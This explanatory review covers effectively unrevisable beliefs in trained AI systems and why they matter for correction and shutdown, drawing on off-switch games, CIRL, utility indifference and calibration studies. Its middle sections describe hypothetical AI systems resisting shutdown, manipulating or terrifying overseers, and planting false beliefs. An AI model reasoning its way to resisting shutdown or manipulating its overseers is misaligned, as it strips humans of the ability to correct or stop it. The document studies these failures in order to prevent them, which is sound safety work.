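# Detecting effectively unrevisable beliefs in trained AI systems

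## What is an effectively unrevisable belief?

An effectively unrevisable belief is one that would not change under any evidence, correction or ordinary retraining its holder could realistically receive, even if it could change in principle. This is a working definition, because researchers have not agreed on one. The holder here is a trained AI system, which in most of the research is a large language model. Developers train this kind of neural network on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

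To understand the definition, readers need to know what it means for a network to believe something and how much evidence it should take to change a belief.

### What "belief" means for a language model

Researchers look for a model's beliefs in its statements, its choices, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, credit a model with a belief if it endorses a proposition, offers reasons for it and draws inferences from it. Researchers often also want to measure the model's credence, the probability it gives to the proposition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common ways to do this. The first is to ask the model how confident it is. The second is to ask the same question many times and count the answers.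 If 95 out of 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the model's credence that he directed it is about 95%. The third is to present the proposition with the choice "True or False?" and measure the probability the model gives to "True" as the next token.

These readings can disagree. A model may express 80% confidence by giving its bare answer a token probability of 80%, or by giving a probability of 100% to the answer followed by the words "I am 80% sure of it". *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear whether the token probability or the stated confidence reflects the model's real credence. Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, the usual techniques for measuring them may not track them, in which case most published claims about what models believe, and how strongly, are false.

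Later work on choices has eased that worry somewhat, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated a belief as a hidden number and tested whether one number could account for everything a model did. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a kidney test, players who might be the werewolf in a bluffing game, and social science experiments with a result to guess. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including a stated probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets at various odds. They inferred the hidden number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out outputs correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weak models were much worse. In the best models, the stated probability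 alone recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the full set, so asking a model for its probability is a better method than it looks. However, every task was a single decision about a yes-or-no fact, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

To read a belief from activations, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal numbers as input and outputs whether the model represents a sentence as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for counting what a probe finds as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer correctly, coherent enough that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. The paper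 sets these conditions because early probes failed to detect truth reliably. Probes that had scored above 80% on a set of common facts dropped to between 40 and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which showed that they had been detecting something other than truth.

Some critics reject talk of belief in language models, arguing that a model only predicts sequences and so cannot really know or believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the network earns the reward. They compare training to natural selection, which rewarded reproduction but still produced humans who track the truth at least some of the time. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend the middle position that people may ascribe beliefs to chatbots, because belief is an undemanding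 state, but should be much more cautious about ascribing consciousness.

Hase and colleagues raise the doubt that matters most for revisability, which is that a model trained on the writing of millions of people may have no single belief to revise. Such a model may be less like an agent than like a simulator of agents, each with its own opinions, or like a database that stores what people wrote. If a correction takes hold in one context but not in another, the failure alone does not show whether the cause is a belief that resists revision, a poor method of correction, or a different simulated speaker.

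### Evidence on a scale that adds up

How far should a given piece of evidence move a credence? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. If a statement has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the statement is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

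The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor. A factor of 10 means the evidence is ten times as probable if the statement is true as if it is false.

Since independent factors multiply, their logarithms add. Alan Turing used this in codebreaking during the Second World War. He measured evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper typeset long after his death. A factor of 10 is 10 decibans, and a factor of 2 is about 3. A credence p can be put on the same scale by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p). Even odds are then 0 decibans, 99% is about +20, and one in a million is about −60.

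A model might assign a credence of one in a million to some statement and then receive independent pieces of evidence for it, each with a Bayes factor of 10.

| Items seen | Log-odds (decibans) | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | −40 | 0.01% |
| 4 | −20 | 1% |
| 5 | −10 | 9% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | +10 | 91% |
| 8 | +20 | 99% |

Six items bring the model to even odds. Each item contributes equally, but the right-hand column barely changes over the first four, so an observer who watched only that column might well conclude that the belief was stuck.

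A low credence after strong evidence doesn't prove stubbornness. In an example from Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*, about one blood donor in 100,000 has HIV, and a positive screening test multiplies the odds of infection by 500. The chance of infection after a positive test is then about one in 200, so a donor who updates correctly will still think infection unlikely.

Adding the items of evidence works only if they are independent. Turing specified that they must be independent both if the statement is true and if it is false. For example, six newspapers that reprint the same agency report count as one item.

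In one setting, language models update approximately in this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave three small models up to 128 sample exchanges in which an assistant answered in character, for instance as a narcissist, and measured how readily the models adopted the character. A formula that adds log prior odds to a log Bayes factor predicted the main model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Like the table's last column, the curve was flat, then steep, then flat again. Unlike in the simple sum, each further example counted for less than the one before. The "belief" in these experiments was mostly about which character to play, so the result supports log-odds as a sensible scale for models but doesn't show that they weigh evidence about the world correctly.

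### Why zero is different

A credence of exactly 0 has odds of 0, and multiplying 0 by any finite Bayes factor still gives 0. On the log-odds scale, this credence lies at minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move it. A credence of exactly 1 lies at plus infinity and can't be moved either.

Cromwell's rule says that no factual claim should get a probability of 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change that probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley wanted to leave a little probability even for the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts could return with samples of the cheese without changing anyone's mind. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* gives a version of the rule that exempts statements that logic can prove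 true or false.

Bayesians still disagree about whether coherence forbids extreme credences in factual matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The textbook procedure for learning itself produces such credences, because the reasoner must assign exactly zero to every possibility that conflicts with the new evidence. If the reasoner misread the evidence, no later observation can raise those credences above zero.

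For a language model, a probability of exactly zero is mostly a limiting case, because the softmax function that turns the network's final scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, aside from rounding. The practical problem is a credence that could change only with evidence that nobody will ever be able to supply.

### What "effectively" adds

Whether a belief is effectively unrevisable depends on its setting as well as its credence. Suppose a model gives a claim a credence of −600 decibans, so that it needs evidence favoring the claim by a factor of 10^60 to reach even odds. If the claim is that a certain coin has two heads, 200 heads in a row would be enough, because each adds about 3 decibans. But if the claim is about what two people agreed in a private meeting twenty years ago, the only evidence may be a memo and one surviving witness, which would leave the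 belief effectively unrevisable. Anyone who uses the term therefore has to say what evidence could plausibly arrive in the setting they mean.

The starting credence is only half of the matter, because the Bayes factors are also the system's own. Suppose a system thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a given source would report an event that never happened. The bottom of the fraction is then 0.01 and the top cannot exceed 1, so the source is worth 20 decibans at most. Asking it again adds little, since a source that invents a story will usually repeat it. Now suppose the system regards any document a user shows it as equally likely to turn up whether the claim is true or false. Each document is worth nothing, and a quite moderate credence of 10% will sit still under a mountain of them. An extreme probability is therefore neither necessary for an effectively unrevisable belief nor, as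 the coin shows, enough for one. (How many observations a credence is worth, its weight, is a further quantity that the probability leaves out.)

### Three ways to revise a belief

One way to change a model's belief is to put evidence, such as documents, search results or measurements, in its context, the text it reads before answering. Another is direct correction, where a user or developer tells the model that it is wrong, perhaps without offering evidence. The third is to change the weights, the learned numbers that define the network, by further training or a targeted edit.

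Evidence and correction given in context normally affect a model only while that text remains there. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a new conversation starts from the same weights with no memory of the old one, so a model can fully concede a point in one conversation and hold its original view in the next. Smolin and Wilder measured how far beliefs can drift within one exchange. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A belief that looks fixed in one conversation may therefore depend partly on the text already in that conversation, so a fair test needs to be repeated in new ones.

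A belief can resist one of these methods and yield to another. Sokol and colleagues got models to abandon 2+2=4 through general arguments about knowledge and certainty, without giving any evidence against the sum. Editing a model's weights can change one belief without updating the beliefs that depend on it. Hase and colleagues often saw this when they trained a small model on an artificial world whose facts they controlled, edited single facts, and compared the results with what an ideal Bayesian would conclude. Researchers treat how deep such a change goes as a separate question, called belief depth.

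Activation steering is a laboratory technique in which a researcher adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering shifts the log-odds by a roughly constant amount on top of whatever the context contributes, as if someone had changed the prior. Steering doesn't change the weights and lasts only while the researcher applies it.

Under the working definition, a belief is effectively unrevisable only if every realistic method of changing it fails. A belief that withstands every argument in conversation but gives way to an afternoon of further training should be described only as stubborn in conversation. The definition specifies "ordinary" retraining because a developer willing to wreck the rest of the model can always overwrite its weights.

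### Look-alikes

A fixed verbal habit is the easiest thing to mistake for an unrevisable belief. Training can leave a model with a stock sentence that it produces whenever a topic comes up. If the model keeps producing that sentence while its decisions and bets shift with the evidence, its belief has changed. The reverse happens when a model says "you're right" but goes on acting as before. Smolin and Wilder's approach of checking many kinds of output against one inferred number is a way to tell these cases apart.

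Some beliefs last because nobody has challenged them. Sokol and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks a friend still lives in Germany. The person may hold this belief confidently for years, then drop it on hearing that the friend has moved. A long record of identical answers from a model is equally weak evidence that its belief is unrevisable if no one ever gave it a reason to answer differently.

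Justified certainty is harder to distinguish from an effectively unrevisable belief, because a system that could never be persuaded to give up 2+2=4 technically meets the definition. But no realistic observation ought to count against 2+2=4, so the system is not wrong to keep believing it. The cases worth detecting are those in which a sensible reasoner with the same evidence would have changed its mind. Sokol and colleagues distinguish how certain a belief is from how central it is, meaning how much else would have to change if the belief were given up. Arithmetic is certain, and it is also central because all counting and measuring depend on it. The belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain is about as certain, but far less depends on it.

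Even arithmetic may be revisable in principle. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that no statement is immune to revision. He saw beliefs as a web in which those near the middle are hard to give up because so many others depend on them, though any of them could be abandoned under enough pressure. Hase and colleagues draw on this view when they say developers should be able to change even a model's core beliefs, if only to test whether their tools work on the hardest cases. They make an exception for 2+2=5, which they think a belief revision method might reasonably leave out.

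## Why would such beliefs matter for correcting or shutting down an AI system?

A corrigible system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Ordinary software is corrigible by default, since engineers can stop and rewrite a program regardless of what it is computing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that the problem arises when a system becomes capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code or persuading its programmers not to use it. Such a system could have reason to do either even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the system is still running.

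One proposed way to keep an AI system correctable is to make it unsure whether its plan is good for people. It then has a reason to let people stop it, because they may know something it doesn't. If this doubt is what keeps the system correctable, a mistaken belief that no realistic evidence can change removes its reason to let people stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea mathematically with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action but does not know exactly what the action is worth to the human, a value called U. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximize value for the human.

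Suppose the human is rational, meaning that they know U and allow the action exactly when U is not negative. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so it is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off on its average estimate alone, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is what it gains by deferring:

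gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The reasoning is the same as in the general theorem that free information never hurts a decision maker, because the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would carry no information about U, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

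The more certain a robot is of U, the value of its action to the human, the less it gains by letting the human decide whether to switch it off. A robot that is fully certain learns nothing by waiting for a rational human, so it gains nothing, and it loses by waiting for a human who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. That is sensible for the car, but a robot that was certain but wrong about U would also deny competent adults an off switch.

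They also worked out the case of a human who sometimes errs, assuming that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here R measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty, σ², multiplies the only term that can be positive, so when σ² is close to zero, only the loss from being overruled remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves, for several models of imperfect humans, that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

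A robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless to them, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

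### A worked example

Suppose an action is worth +1 to the human if it is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, and the robot assigns probability e to harm. Acting at once has an expected value of (1 − e) − 10e, or 1 − 11e. Waiting for a rational human to decide has an expected value of 1 − e, because the human blocks the action if it is harmful. As long as e is small enough for the action to look worthwhile, waiting therefore adds 10e.

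Now suppose that asking takes time and human attention, which lowers the payoff by 0.01. The robot asks only if the gain from asking, 10e, is greater than 0.01, so e must be greater than 0.001. At e = one in a million, the gain is 0.00001, a thousandth of the loss, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

People might still order the AI system to stop. Suppose they give a shutdown command 95% of the time when the system's action is harmful and 5% of the time when it is fine. The command has a Bayes factor of 95/5 = 19, or about 13 decibans, in favor of the action being harmful. The action stops looking worthwhile once the odds that it is harmful exceed 1 to 10.

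| Independent commands | Credence that the action is harmful | Expected value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0019% | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.036% | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.68% | +0.93 |
| 4 | 11.5% | −0.27 |

After the first command, the robot is still more than 99.99% sure that the action is fine and that the human has made a mistake. Changing its decision takes four independent commands, and commands from four engineers who have all read the same faulty log count as only one.

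With the same numbers, suppose that asking itself has no drawback but the human errs 5% of the time. Asking then helps only when e is above about 0.5%, which is also the level above which a single command would change the robot's decision. Information is useful only if it could change a decision, so below that level the robot has no reason to ask or to obey.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same mechanism. A human request to stop is a credible warning that something terrible may happen, so an agent that cares about people should become more willing to shut down when it receives one. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something foul but drops it when told to. A command is more likely to be enough when the possible harm is larger. If the agent initially put the probability of harm at one in a million, a single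 command would be enough if the harm were more than about 53,000 times as large as the benefit, instead of ten times. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the shutdown worry could reply that agents will be badly confused about what people want, but asks them to argue for that assumption. An effectively unrevisable belief that a catastrophic action is harmless would be one way for an agent to be confused like this.

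Other work has found reasons not to defer that don't involve overconfidence. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot have different information, and it may not be worthwhile for the robot to wait for the human even if the human is rational. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

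### When the doubt leaves something out

The case for waiting assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the ways in which it may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) presents a series of small games in which this assumption fails. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns what a human wants by observing the human.) In these games the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has mistakenly changed a minus sign to a plus, so that the robot calculates the gamble's value as either 2 or +54.

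Both of those numbers are greater than 1, so a machine with the slip takes the gamble whatever the human's preference is, even if the human reveals it. The slip and the bad preference coincide 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever they do.

Adding a shutdown command does not help. The machine treats the command as further evidence about the preference, which by its own calculation has no bearing on the decision, so even a command with an enormous Bayes factor would change nothing. Whether the reward formula has the wrong sign does matter, but the machine assigns that possibility zero probability. Carey notes that a mistaken prior can cause the same failure.

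Soares and colleagues describe a hypothetical machine that would resist correction even without a programming error. Its designers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction but leave it uncertain how to do so. They expect that if it does something alarming, they can simply tell it that they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether the aim itself is wrong.

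Carey found that hard-wiring the machine to obey shutdown commands restored an average gain of 0.9 for the human. The gain disappeared once the machine had a route that avoided the place where it could receive the command. Carey favors a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify, which would work even if the prior, the reward formula and much else were wrong. The rest of the system would need no reason to remove the module, and ideally a slight reason to keep it.

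### Fully updated deference

An AI may resolve its doubts about which goal is right, even if those doubts were well chosen. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates this with an AI that gives a credence of one third to each of three possible goals. No single outcome serves all three well, and the AI believes that people know which goal is right. It begins to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers moving towards the shutdown button, and infers that the first goal is wrong, which leaves it with a credence of one half in each of the other two. A compromise might serve neither, while people left to themselves would pursue the right one, so the AI has a good reason to let them shut it down.

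But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is much more capable than they are, it will expect this to turn out better than leaving the work to them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this already has a reason to resist shutdown.

According to Arbital, designers could not prevent this by making the right goal impossible to learn. The AI defers only because it believes people's behaviour reflects the right goal, so it can learn about the goal from that behaviour. If no observation could ever settle which goal was right, the AI would eventually average over the goals it still considered possible and pursue that average as if it were a fixed goal.

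Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that this is only a problem if the right goal was missing from the start. If the AI had the right goal among its candidates and learned it correctly, it would be right that people were better off if it kept running. Arbital accepts this, but adds that anyone who knew how to write such a starting set of beliefs, or prior, could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it could and would not need a shutdown button. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can write such a prior. Nobody can yet show that they have, so a method that works only when the prior is right offers little protection against a wrong one.

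Another reply is that a proper Bayesian's doubt never falls to zero, so enough opposing evidence can always increase it again. A good reasoner that sees what it considered a one-in-a-billion event should also look for a hypothesis it has missed, instead of attributing it to chance.

All of that is true, but the worked example shows why it's not enough. The robot stopped asking when its credence that the action is harmful was one in a thousand, which is well above zero. If that credence were one in a billion, it would take seven independent shutdown commands, each with a Bayes factor of 19, to make the robot reconsider. Seven people with independent grounds for alarm may not exist, or may not all speak up before the action is complete.

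The other answer to this reply is that a designer's prior can give the right goal zero probability from the start, by leaving it out of the hypotheses the AI considers. No evidence can then raise that probability. Some defenders find this implausible for any capable AI, since a mind that could not entertain a new hypothesis would be hopeless at science.

That objection is strong for beliefs about the world but much weaker for beliefs about what is worth pursuing. An incomplete physical theory will eventually make a wrong prediction, which gives scientists a reason to look for a better one, but a mistaken rule about what counts as good need not produce any wrong predictions. The machine in Soares and colleagues' example could correctly predict that people would beg it to stop drugging them. It would still be wrong about what their protests are evidence of, and getting better at prediction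 would not expose that error.

### Could a fixed belief make a system safer?

If uncertainty is this hard to get right, designers might instead give the AI a fixed, convenient belief. An AI certain that nobody would ever press its shutdown button would have no reason to guard the button. Researchers have mostly studied utility indifference, a way to get the same behaviour through the AI's goals rather than its beliefs.

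Soares and colleagues give an agent two scoring rules, one for normal work and one for shutting down, and a shutdown button determines which applies. The agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button if shutdown scores too low, but if it scores too high, the agent will want them to press it and may do something harmful to make sure they do. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down as a deliberate failsafe, and acknowledges a similar danger, that the AI might shut itself down in some terrible way, such as blowing up the world.

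Utility indifference balances the two rules. If someone presses the button, the agent gets its shutdown score plus a compensation:

compensation = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the compensation is fixed and the agent can improve its score only by shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues prove that, before a press, the agent behaves exactly like one that has the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference and this kind of ignorance as separate approaches, but reports that they are equivalent in a certain sense.

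A simple bet shows the trouble with acting on a false belief. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. In evaluating this plan, the agent considers only cases where the button stays unpressed, and in all of those the coin landed heads. The arm therefore appears to be worth 10, so the agent builds it.

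An agent that reasons as if nobody can press its shutdown button becomes dangerous when people control that button. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how such an agent would have a reason to terrify its users after every setback. If terrified users would always press the button, the agent concludes that setbacks can't happen, because each one would lead to a press it treats as impossible.

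Indifference also does not carry over to anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery. The agent would not accept any inconvenience to make the machinery halt on a shutdown command, because the compensation covers whatever it would lose if someone pressed the button. Carey tested a simple version of indifference and found it similarly fragile. A faulty machine let people shut it down when avoiding the button reduced its reward by 0.01, but avoided the button when doing so increased its reward by 0.01.

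An agent built for indifference may still know that people are likely to press the button. Developers might instead try to implant the false belief that no one will press it, for instance by synthetic document finetuning (further training on generated documents that all support a chosen claim). The agent would have the same bad incentives, and a further problem if someone did press the button. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence, so an agent that had given the press a probability of zero couldn't use the rule to update its beliefs. An agent that had been almost certain could still update, but it might well conclude that its sensor was broken.

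Fixed deference, in which designers give the system an unshakeable belief that its overseers know better than it does, is a more attractive candidate. Its main benefit is protection against manipulation. A system that treats every message as evidence can be manipulated by anyone who can produce convincing messages. If four genuine commands are enough to stop a harmful action, an attacker could forge four to stop a useful one. A patient attacker could also use forged messages to persuade the system that its real overseers are impostors. A system that never revised its view of whom to obey would be immune to such arguments.

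A system with an unrevisable belief that it should defer to its overseers would also disregard sound evidence against deferring. If the developers had named the wrong overseers, or an attacker had stolen the overseers' credentials, the system would keep deferring whatever the evidence. Legitimate overseers also make mistakes, and a car that always deferred to its passengers would let a toddler switch it off. Fixed deference doesn't prevent the system from manipulating its overseers either. If it is certain that whatever they approve is good, it will treat approval won through flattery or fear like any other approval. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would solve this, because an agent that still gained from misleading people would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover.

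A firm belief is safest where people are unlikely to learn something that should change it and an attacker would gain a lot by changing it. The belief that an AI system should stop when its authorized operators say so fits this description fairly well. But the system has to be able to update its beliefs about who those operators are, because operators leave and passwords leak.

### Designs that do not depend on doubt

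Developers can also settle how a system responds to shutdown without making its beliefs harder or easier to revise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed doing this by shaping an agent's preferences. As Thorstad explains, Thornley first proved that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent will reliably act to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run over the one it expects from being shut down. Thornley proposes removing that preference by giving the agent preferences only between histories in which it runs for the same length of time before shutdown. The agent would want to do as well as possible however long it ran, but would have no preference between a shorter and a longer run.

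*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* calls this the POST-Agents Proposal, after "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the proposal would not require an agent to be uncertain about its objectives. An agent could be certain that its action was good and still have no reason to resist shutdown to gain time to carry it out.

Thorstad describes an early test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where stepping on a button lengthened the game. The agents learned to choose between short and long games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that this kind of safety sacrifices a lot of performance. If a game lasts two steps and the button adds three more, the trained agent will still play the short version about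 half the time, however many more coins it could reach in the long one. An agent can often do more good by continuing to run, and one that is neutral about whether it continues gives up that good even when nobody has asked it to stop.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps the agent's preference for doing its task well but ranks four other goals above it. The agent's score rewards, in descending order of weight, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower goals can make up for failing to wait for approval.

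For example, suppose the task is worth at most 10 in either direction and has a weight of 1. Weights of 43 on waiting, 22 on truthfulness and 21 on avoiding irreversible effects are then just enough to make the agent wait. It scores +43 if it waits and −43 if it acts on its own, a difference of 86. Truthfulness can shift the total by at most 44, irreversible effects by 21 and the task by 20, for a total of 85. This comparison doesn't depend on the credence e from the worked example, so the agent would wait whether e was one in a million or zero.

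Nayebi proves this for a one-round version of the off-switch game, and also proves that if the agent has learned the five parts imperfectly, the chance of failure grows at most in proportion to the errors. The guarantee covers obedience but not good results, because an agent that defers faithfully can still do harm if its overseers approve harmful actions. However, Nayebi shows that the human does not lose on average if the overseers stop every action they expect to be harmful and shutdown itself is safe. No general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, though people can check its behaviour over a limited period.

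*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining the uncertainty of the off-switch game with preferences that leave some options unranked, as Thornley's do, and with "non-Archimedean" utilities, in which one consideration can outweigh another by more than any finite amount. Such utilities are a stricter form of Nayebi's widely spaced weights.

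An agent's factual beliefs still matter in all of these designs. In Nayebi's scheme, for example, the agent calculates the penalty for damaging its off switch by comparing how likely it thinks the switch is to work before and after an action. An agent that was certain the switch was already broken would calculate no penalty for cutting the wire.

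## Do language models give probabilities too close to 0 or 1?

Language models often state more confidence than their accuracy supports, and even the strongest ones do so on hard questions. Most of the evidence comes from calibration tests, which compare the probabilities a model states with how often the statements turn out to be true. These tests seldom check whether new evidence would change the model's answer.

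An extreme probability is still a warning sign because it takes more evidence to overturn, but we can't tell from the probability alone how the model would respond to that evidence.

### Spoken and token probabilities

A model can answer "0%" or "100%". Taken literally, these answers are credences that no evidence could change, which Cromwell's rule warns against. The model's token probabilities, however, never quite reach 0 or 1.

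Models seem to use the ends of the probability scale to mean impossible and certain. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions of probability. The models put "impossible" at about 0 and "certain" at about 100, with almost no variation. They put "possible" at about 51 on average, compared with about 37 for people.

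Rounding is a bigger problem. If a model answers in whole percentages, "100%" may stand for anything above 99.5%, which means about 23 decibans or more, with no upper limit. One piece of contrary evidence with a Bayes factor of 200 would bring a model at the bottom of that range back to even odds, but a model further up might need more evidence than anyone could collect. A tester could ask for finer answers, such as one in a thousand or one in a million, but this helps only if the model can tell such small chances apart.

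*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that small models largely fail to give intervals that contain the true answer as often as requested. Its benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions from school science contests, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10^13 for the pennies. The models had to give intervals that would contain the true answer 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% of the time. On average, the 99% intervals contained it only about 65% of the time, and asking for more certainty barely changed that rate. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

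Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with a "perception tunnel". In their theory, a model has a sensible distribution over possible answers, but each time it answers, it sees only a random part of that distribution and treats it as the whole. If that part holds 65% of the probability, the model's intervals can contain the correct answer at most 65% of the time, whatever confidence level the tester requests. The theory fits the data, but so does the possibility that models simply give intervals of a familiar width out of habit.

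There is some evidence that the wider spread exists inside the model. GPT-4o-mini's stated 99% intervals contained the truth 64% of the time, while 99% intervals built from the token probabilities of its possible answers contained it 90% of the time. The model therefore stated more certainty than its token probabilities implied.

### How far confidence outruns accuracy

Larger models also give intervals that are too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. Depending on the model and its settings, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Within the Claude family, the large Opus model reached 42.6% and the small Haiku model 9.5%. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently improve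 the results. Some questions were vague, such as what share of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", but a well-calibrated model would have widened its interval to account for the vagueness.

Both teams were able to correct the model's intervals after it produced them, using a technique called conformal prediction. They compared a sample of the intervals with the known answers, measured how far off they typically were, and widened the rest accordingly. This brought coverage close to the intended level. Users get better intervals, but the model's own credence doesn't change, so a system acting on that credence would behave as before.

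On questions with a single answer, results for recent models vary widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. On the log-odds scale, its confidence was 18 decibans, and its accuracy justified about 7. One piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of about 13 would cancel the excess. In one part of the test, models from six labs gave a total of 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with a stated confidence above 80.

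*ConfidenceBench* (2026) suggests that the problem is milder in the best models. It reports calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The gap was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than any of the models. Models can also be underconfident about some scientific evidence.

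Models can be badly overconfident even when their probabilities are far from 0 or 1. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They dropped 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was unclear. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

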